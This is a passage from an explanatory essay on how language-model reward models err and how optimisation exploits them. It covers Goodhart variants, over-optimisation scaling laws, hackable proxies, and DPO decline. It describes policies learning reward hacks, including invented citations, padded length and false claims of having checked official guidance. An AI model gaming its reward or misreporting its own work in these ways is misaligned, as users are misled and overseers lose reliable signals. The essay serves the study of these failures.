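| Answers a similar but different question | 45% | 90% |
| Cites invented cases | 34% | 98% |
| Removes caveats such as "likely" or "generally" | 21% | 77% |

The model that scored lowest on missing caveats preferred the overconfident answer in nearly four out of five pairs, although it averaged 74% over the whole test. Hosking and colleagues found the same kind of error in human raters. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since one 3-billion-parameter model averaged 82.8% and the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%. Each legal flaw had only about 70 test pairs, so small differences in the table mean little.

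Liu and colleagues also ran the eight models on the hard part of RM-Bench, an earlier test of whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style. On its chat questions, seven of the eight preferred the correct answer less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a single general bias towards polished writing lay behind the failures. A reward model's last layer multiplies a long list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, so any pattern in those numbers that lines up with the weights raises the score. They compared the pattern associated with each type of failure with one that separates long, elaborate answers from short ones. The average similarity was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Style is therefore part of the problem, but correcting for style or length would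 leave much of it in place.

A reward model is also less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and its score doesn't show how familiar an answer is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

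### Why good accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the same answer as the raters in comparisons it hasn't seen. This is a reasonable first check, since a reward model that often disagrees with raters is unlikely to be useful. But if the test comparisons come from the same kind of raters as the training data, they contain the same biases. A reward model that has learned the raters' preference for long or confident answers will then get a higher accuracy than one that hasn't.

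The test answers are also a poor match for training, because they come from models before optimisation, whereas training applies the reward model to whatever the policy writes as it changes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one answer out of a thousand, and the reward model wrongly scores those answers five points above the rest. Only about one random pair in 500 contains the mistake, so it can reduce accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which few tests would detect. If the other answers all score about the same, the optimal policy makes the mistake in 13% of its answers at β = 1, and in 96% at β = 0.5.

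RewardHackBench partly avoids this problem by planting flaws, but it can only include flaws that somebody thought of. Liu and colleagues also didn't test how the eight models behave when a policy is trained against them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the answers a policy is likely to write. If those scores are almost equal, they provide little training signal, even when their order is perfect. Rescaling helps if all the scores are too close together, but not if the reward model spreads out the scores of unlikely answers and bunches those of likely ones.

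"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether proxy or true, is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the initial policy's answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. For example, a reward model might score one excellent answer far above the rest but rank every pair of the other answers in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be 0.2%, yet training against it would still lead to the excellent answer.

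Accuracy still matters because, as Razin and colleagues point out, a less accurate reward model is more prone to reward hacking. If the reward model gives high scores to mistakes, widely spread scores presumably make the policy learn those mistakes faster too. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with more variance could even give better results than training on the true reward. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy quickly may be almost useless for another. A benchmark that tests reward models on their own can't detect this.

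## How does optimisation find the errors?

A reward model's mistakes do little harm until a policy writes answers that trigger them. Suppose a chatbot is learning to answer tax questions, and the reward model scores an answer two points too high if it ends with "I have checked this carefully". Careful answers often ended that way in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

The policy picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its answers to the same question vary. Perhaps one in a hundred ends with the phrase. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, but the score doesn't show which part of an answer raised it, so the algorithm adjusts every token. Over many batches, most of these adjustments cancel out, because a greeting or a choice of synonym appears in both high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The phrase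 appears repeatedly in answers with high scores, so its adjustments add up. If each update multiplies the phrase's odds by 1.2, it goes from 1% of answers to half of them in about 25 updates, and to 99% in about 50.

Later answers vary around the new habit, and some might end with "I have checked this against the official guidance". If the reward model scores those answers higher still, the same process makes that ending common, and some later answers may name a paragraph of guidance that doesn't exist. The chatbot now makes false claims about its own work. It never had to intend to deceive anyone, because the process needs only varied answers, a score and an update.

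The loop also helps explain why training tends to favour the easiest ways to earn reward, as it did in the experiments with several rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. If the policy produces the invented argument more often, training reinforces it more often.

Best-of-n sampling can find errors too, but it always draws from the unchanged model. If three independent features each appear in one answer in a hundred, an answer with all three turns up about once in a million draws. Reinforcement learning can reach that answer in stages if each feature raises the score on its own, because training makes one feature common before the next has to appear. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it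 grew slowly with n.

### Four ways a measure fails as a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

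Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure, because choosing the top score selects for luck as well as quality. If hurried raters score a hundred condolence letters, the top-scoring letter is probably good, but it probably also had a generous rater.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. Instructions for assembling a bed may improve as they grow from 50 words to 300, so a reward model learns that longer is better. It then scores 3,000-word instructions even higher, although people don't want to read instructions that long.

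In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. People who know a subject well often cite sources, so the answers raters prefer contain more citations. Adding citations to a poorly informed answer raises its score without making it better informed.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the measure. For example, a policy that could predict which links raters never open might cite those links for its weakest claims. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because they considered the models too weak for such strategies. They warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

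One flaw can belong to several categories. A preference for length is causal if informative answers tend to be long but length doesn't make them informative, and extremal if length helps only up to a point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to correct, because Bayesian reasoning can be used to lower a high score by the amount probably due to luck. The extremal kind is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

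### Noise alone does not make quality fall

Regressional Goodhart has a simple formula. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is a half, and an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the fraction is a quarter and the gain is 0.5.

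The fraction shrinks as the error grows, but it stays positive. A higher score is therefore always some evidence of higher quality, so stronger selection gives better answers on average, even if most of the apparent gain is luck. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall, which this formula cannot produce. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The formula also doesn't apply if the errors aren't normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, quality can fall as scores rise among the highest-scoring answers.

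A single rare mistake can do the same. Suppose that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary answers, and the average answer scores 0. One answer in a thousand cites an invented source. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model gives it 8. If a developer uses best-of-n sampling, the answers it keeps have these averages:

| n | Chance that a flawed answer is among the n | Average score | Average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
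|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 8.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its flaw is almost invisible at n = 16 and makes the selected answers worse than unselected ones at n = 1,000. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

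### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

These examples use particular flaws, which leaves open whether a proxy can be imperfect but harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines this question. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

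Their cleaning robot example shows that a harmless simplification is sometimes possible. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of cleaned rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

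A language model has many more possible policies, because it can write each answer with any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two gives every policy the same value.

Even a proxy that puts all the answers in the right order can fail this test. Suppose there are three possible answers to a request:

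| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both the true reward and the proxy. A policy that always writes B averages 1 on the true reward and 1.5 on the proxy. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The condition is narrow because a policy's value is the average reward of its answers, weighted by how often it writes each one. If the proxy gets the relative size of any gap between answers wrong, it will misrank some pair of policies that mix those answers in different proportions. For a single prompt, the only safe changes to the true reward are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only policies that do well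 on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

One theorem states that for any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, because it fails if the policies all lie along a single line from one pattern of behaviour to another. But preference fine-tuning adjusts probabilities almost continuously, so the finite case offers developers little reassurance.

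The definition is very strict. It counts a tiny disagreement as much as a disastrous one, and it includes policies that training would never reach. It also includes policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even when they are unlikely to matter. As an example, Skalse and colleagues say an agent would be very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive" as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable.

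Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice. They conclude that developers should treat a learned reward as an aid to training and check the resulting policy before deploying it.

### How much would the proxy need to know?

Skalse and colleagues show that optimisation can go wrong, but not how badly or how often. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. They consider objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

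A simplified version of their model has an endless list of possible outcomes. Each has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others, and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Nobody knows which outcomes are attainable when the designer fixes the proxy. The agent then learns which ones are, and chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

Specifying one safe outcome would be almost useless here, because it would almost certainly be unattainable. The agent has to go about a million places down the proxy's ranking, on average, before it reaches something it can achieve. The proxy must therefore be reliable over a huge number of outcomes. In this version, Marklund and colleagues' lower bound is

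information in the proxy ≥ D / (probability that an outcome is attainable)

D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first comes up "safe" as often as the designer requires, and the second as often as a random outcome is safe. If the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time, D is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, or 2.3 billion if each outcome were attainable with a probability of one in a billion.

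Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than the value of acting without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. In their model, the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot controlled by a random network would probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world in pursuit of it.

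The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never updates it.
- The agent knows the environment and fully maximises the proxy.
- The value of one outcome says nothing about the value of any other.
- The true value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it.

The third assumption fits learned rewards poorly, since a reward model trained on some condolence letters can give useful scores to others. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, which lets the agent generalise within a group but not between groups. They argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. However, a real reward model also starts from a network pretrained on a great deal of text about what people value, so the bound doesn't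 translate directly into a number of ratings.

Weak optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and however few bits of information the designer supplies, there is some proxy that gives a better result than acting without knowledge if it is optimised weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't give developers a way to find the right level of optimisation for a given reward model.

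*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adapts Marklund and colleagues' model to language models. In this version, the prompt determines which answers are available, quality follows a normal distribution, and an answer that appears in no comparison is on average as good as the starting policy's. Choosing an unrated answer then forgoes a possible improvement but causes no expected harm. The risk of catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' model thus depends heavily on how bad an arbitrary outcome is. A random answer from a chatbot that only writes text is usually gibberish, while a random action by an agent that controls a power grid could cause a blackout.

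### Training reinforces only what the policy tries

Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its proxy, but training might never produce one. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward doesn't automatically become the goal of the system it trains. Instead, reward makes whatever the system just did more likely in similar situations. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but they assume that the learner takes every possible reward into account. Turner compares this to predicting that you would travel across the world to take drugs because they would be extremely rewarding. Most people never come to want this, because they never try the drugs.

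The same reasoning applies to a reward model's errors. An exploit that the policy writes once in a billion answers has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a run of two million answers. Even if it appears, one update may hardly change its probability. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each answer, the average push towards an answer is proportional to how often the policy already writes it. Many errors in a reward model may therefore never affect training, so a theoretical exploit is not necessarily a practical danger.

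Turner's main claim concerns only reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A chatbot that writes long answers because training reinforced them doesn't fit that definition, but it is still exploiting an error. Such habits form when training reinforces sampled behaviour. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used.

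Other methods search for reward more directly. Best-of-n, for example, generates several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern, a writer on AI, disputed Turner's claim and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments on the question, which would help more than further debate over what "target" means.

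Longer training weakens Turner's objection in two ways. First, sampling a hundred times as many answers raises the chance of finding the one-in-a-billion exploit at least once from 0.2% to about 18%, even if its probability never changes. Second, training does change the probabilities, so a series of small, rewarded steps can make an answer likely enough to be sampled even if it was practically impossible at the start. An exploit that needs several changes at once, none of which is rewarded on its own, remains much harder to find.

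More capable policies may also be more likely to exploit the errors from the start of training. If a stronger model writes the same exploit once in ten thousand answers, it will produce it about 200 times in a run of two million answers. Pretraining could raise the starting rate, because a model that has read many sales pitches and flattering letters doesn't have to discover persuasion by trial and error. Turner said in the essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

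Experiments with simpler agents show that better optimisation can uncover new behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. They also describe cases in which true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed.

The direct evidence on larger language models is less clear. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. They tested only these two sizes, both much smaller than today's leading chat models.

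## How much optimisation is too much?

Stiennon and colleagues first measured over-optimisation with human raters in 2020, when they found that approval of summaries rose and then fell as the policy was optimised harder against the reward model. OpenAI's account of the experiment, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, puts the turning point roughly where the summaries' predicted reward matched the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Beyond that point, the policy's summaries scored higher than almost anything a person had written, so the reward model had been trained on few comparable examples.

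OpenAI also published a summary written by a model optimised past the peak. In the original post, a 28-year-old Reddit user asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with an obscene demand to change a policy. The post mentions neither logistics nor a policy.

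Much milder exploitation began before the peak. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the maximum length. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length, so most of the improvement was real.

### A reward model in place of people

To find where the peak lies and what moves it, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with their "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They measured gold scores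 in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no careless choices or disagreements. True reward still rose and then fell, which means more careful raters would not have prevented the decline. It happened because a proxy trained on a limited sample doesn't learn the gold model's scores perfectly.

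Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average true reward R then closely followed one of two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on both the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial rate at which quality improves, and b determines how quickly the improvement fades. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, whereas the ordinary noise in the regressional formula would only lower a.

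The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

and the true reward there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1)

with a true reward of b·exp(a/b − 1).

This example of the best-of-n curve uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, as before.

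| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early loses little of the gain. In this example, best-of-6 gets about three-quarters of the gain that best-of-150 does. Going too far also reduces the gain slowly, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A developer would have to draw 24 million answers to each prompt to lose the whole gain.

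Reinforcement learning has no similar slowdown, because without a KL penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Under the formula, a run stopped halfway to the peak therefore gets about 85% of the maximum gain, while a run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak loses all of it. Both figures hold for any a and b, but they are only as reliable as the two fits.

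The best-of-n formula has better support than most fitted curves. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or 10.0 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimisation, but they preferred it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

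### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every reward model, while b fell as the models grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because the position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b. Using invented values again, with a at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raises the true reward there by about a third.

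More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that always gives the two answers equal scores has a loss of 0.693. Training on the same comparisons again made almost no difference: the average loss on held-out data was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took as many training steps as those four passes and reduced the loss to 0.655.

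Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results. Above the threshold, more data brought higher true reward and less overoptimisation, but a and b followed no simple trend. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data, but their results only weakly supported this.

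The policy's size, by contrast, hardly moved the peak, though the larger policy started from a better position and gained less from training.

The KL divergence at the peak depended heavily on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. This may be partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. If it starts writing "Certainly" where it used to write "Of course", KL divergence rises and quality stays the same. A small, well-aimed change can improve quality while adding little KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore has different effects on the two methods, and no single number of nats marks the point where optimisation becomes excessive.

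It is fairer to compare the two methods at the same proxy reward, where their true rewards were similar. Reinforcement learning was somewhat worse at first but reached a higher peak true reward.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward about the same. It also made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

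A different way to move the peak is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

With k stages, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high, so ten stages would multiply the attainable gain by ten. That can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. They derived the k-fold gain from their fits and did not test it, but it gives a reason to prefer fresh ratings to further training against an old reward model.

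### What the simulation leaves out

The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and one published example shows how its scores can differ from human judgement. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which scored 0.48 under the gold model. Best-of-30,000 selected a sentence that describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which scored 0.55. This counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would say that the sponge is the right answer.

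The simulation measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Real training has both problems, so a policy trained on human ratings could begin to get worse while its score on a gold model is still rising.

Other features of the design could bias the results in either direction. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that a human rater would catch, but people's choices are noisier than the gold model's labels. Nearly all the experiments used InstructGPT's prompts, although Gao and colleagues saw similar curves on WebGPT's questions. The shape of the curves is therefore better established than the values of a and b, which a developer can't apply to a current model.

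### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO never scores the policy's new answers with a reward model that might overrate them, so it could seem less exposed to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still peaks and then falls as optimisation increases.

One study compared DPO with two close relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three measure how much training has increased the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and multiply that increase by β. DPO's loss keeps falling as the product grows. SLiC's loss stops falling once the product reaches 1, and IPO penalises any departure from 1, above or below. When β is 0.1, a product of 1 corresponds to an increase of 10 nats.

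The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each of three methods. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Smaller tests with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons showed a similar pattern.

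With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse as they went through the rest. This decline began during the first pass, whereas developers usually worry about overfitting when a model sees the same examples many times.

IPO moved the policy less for a given β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models did worst, moving furthest from the reference policy and starting to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the policy's size hardly mattered. Size probably matters more in DPO because the policy's own probabilities define the reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and in both studies larger reward models allowed more optimisation.

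The reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b·ln d), fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but aren't enough to determine which curve describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to how little its loss constrains the policy. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether the policy writes A and B half the time each or writes C in nearly every answer, with A and B equally rare. In their experiments on a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the comparison data.

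Length explains only part of the decline. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but quality still peaked and then fell.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer has to test the model's own answers to find the peak. GPT-4 judged the answers in these experiments, so the results are only weak evidence of where human raters would have placed the peak.

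### How much gain can the comparisons support?

Both sets of experiments took the amount of preference data largely as given. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much quality a developer can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K nats. They concluded that the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. More optimisation can therefore help when K is smaller, but when log M is smaller, the number of comparisons limits the gain.

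The result comes from their adaptation of Marklund and colleagues' model, in which quality is normally distributed and an unrated answer is average in expectation. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p the probability that any one answer suits a given prompt, the upper limit on the gain is

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof combines two limits, one of which is on the gain possible for a given KL divergence. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where true reward grows in proportion to d.

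The other limit is the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Choosing any other answer brings no expected gain, so even someone who knew the exact quality of every rated answer could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. That best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. For a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it.

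Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to this limit. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses roughly M comparisons and ranks the answers. When a prompt arrives, the developer draws as many of the suitable answers as the budget allows and chooses the highest-ranked. When both the budget and the data are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows in the same way if the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, though this growth may take more comparisons to appear.

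The returns on extra data are very small. Suppose a developer already has 90,000 comparisons and buys another 90,000. The ceiling rises by a factor of

√(ln 180,000 / ln 90,000) ≈ 1.03

or about 3%. Raising it by 10% would take about 11 times as much data. The increase from doubling is slightly larger if few answers suit each prompt, at about 4.5% when p is 1%.

The useful optimisation budget grows just as slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend keeping K close to ln(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of further optimisation. Developers can't calculate this value for a real model because nobody knows p.

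### Testing the ceiling

In the experimental half of the paper, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model, much larger than the one in the 2022 study. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then used the gold model's labels on these pairs to train proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

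The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For best-of-n, they tried values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average true reward. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same answers according to the formula for the optimal policy. In some runs, they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

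They then fitted four curves to the peak rewards of ten reward models in each setting. Every curve had the form a + b·f(M), with a different function f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
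| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much less decisive between √(log M) and log M, both of which imply sharply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fits significantly better.

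The fitted curves also contain a constant that the theory doesn't have, so the 3% figure doesn't apply to them directly. It is safer to compare improvements within the experiment's range. On the √(log M) curve, doubling the comparisons from 90,000 to 180,000 gives about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

The result is harder to interpret because Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of subjects. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The theory also assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance, so a developer who chose them carefully during training might see a larger improvement.

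The law fitted even though the gold scores for individual prompts weren't normally distributed, so it doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption of normality. But the experiments used no human raters and trained no policies. They tested the peak's height but did not fit how its position changes with M, so the advice to let K grow with log M still rests mainly on the theory.

### Why a ceiling is different from a fall

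Aouad and colleagues' limit levels off once K passes ln(1 + 2pM). Further optimisation can't help beyond that point, and although the formula doesn't imply that it must do harm, Gao and colleagues found that it did.

The difference is in how the proxy scores answers that appear in none of the comparisons. In the theoretical model, the proxy gives every answer its expected quality given all the comparisons, so these unseen answers get the average. For any policy, the expected proxy reward then equals the expected true reward, so raising one raises the other. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort and moves the policy further than necessary, but it doesn't make the answers worse on average.

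A trained reward model may give very high scores to answers unlike any in its comparisons. Optimising for those scores can then make the policy's answers worse than they were at the start. Limited data explains why the gain has a ceiling, but the fall also requires a reward model that is overconfident about unfamiliar answers. Averaging the scores of several reward models, or taking the lowest, is meant to reduce that overconfidence.

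During training, the cautious proxy's reward would level off along with the true reward, because the comparisons don't support a higher score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept rising after the true reward began to fall. A proxy reward that keeps rising through a long run is therefore a reason to collect fresh ratings before training further.

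## Can restraining the optimiser prevent it?

Reward models are most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar answers, so a KL penalty is used to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the reward model's errors should be fairly small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to limit the harm from those errors. Gao and colleagues found that in practice the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

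KL divergence from the reference policy is an imperfect guide to danger. It averages the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the answers the trained policy writes, so a rare answer adds little to it, even if training has made that answer far more likely.

Suppose the reference policy begins half its answers with "Certainly" and half with "Of course", and training makes it always choose "Certainly". This harmless change adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Now suppose the reference policy cites an invented legal case in one answer in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred. This change adds only 0.08 nats. If the reward model overrates these answers by 50 points, the average proxy reward rises by half a point, and with β at 0.1 the KL penalty subtracts less than a hundredth of a point.

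### Heavy-tailed errors

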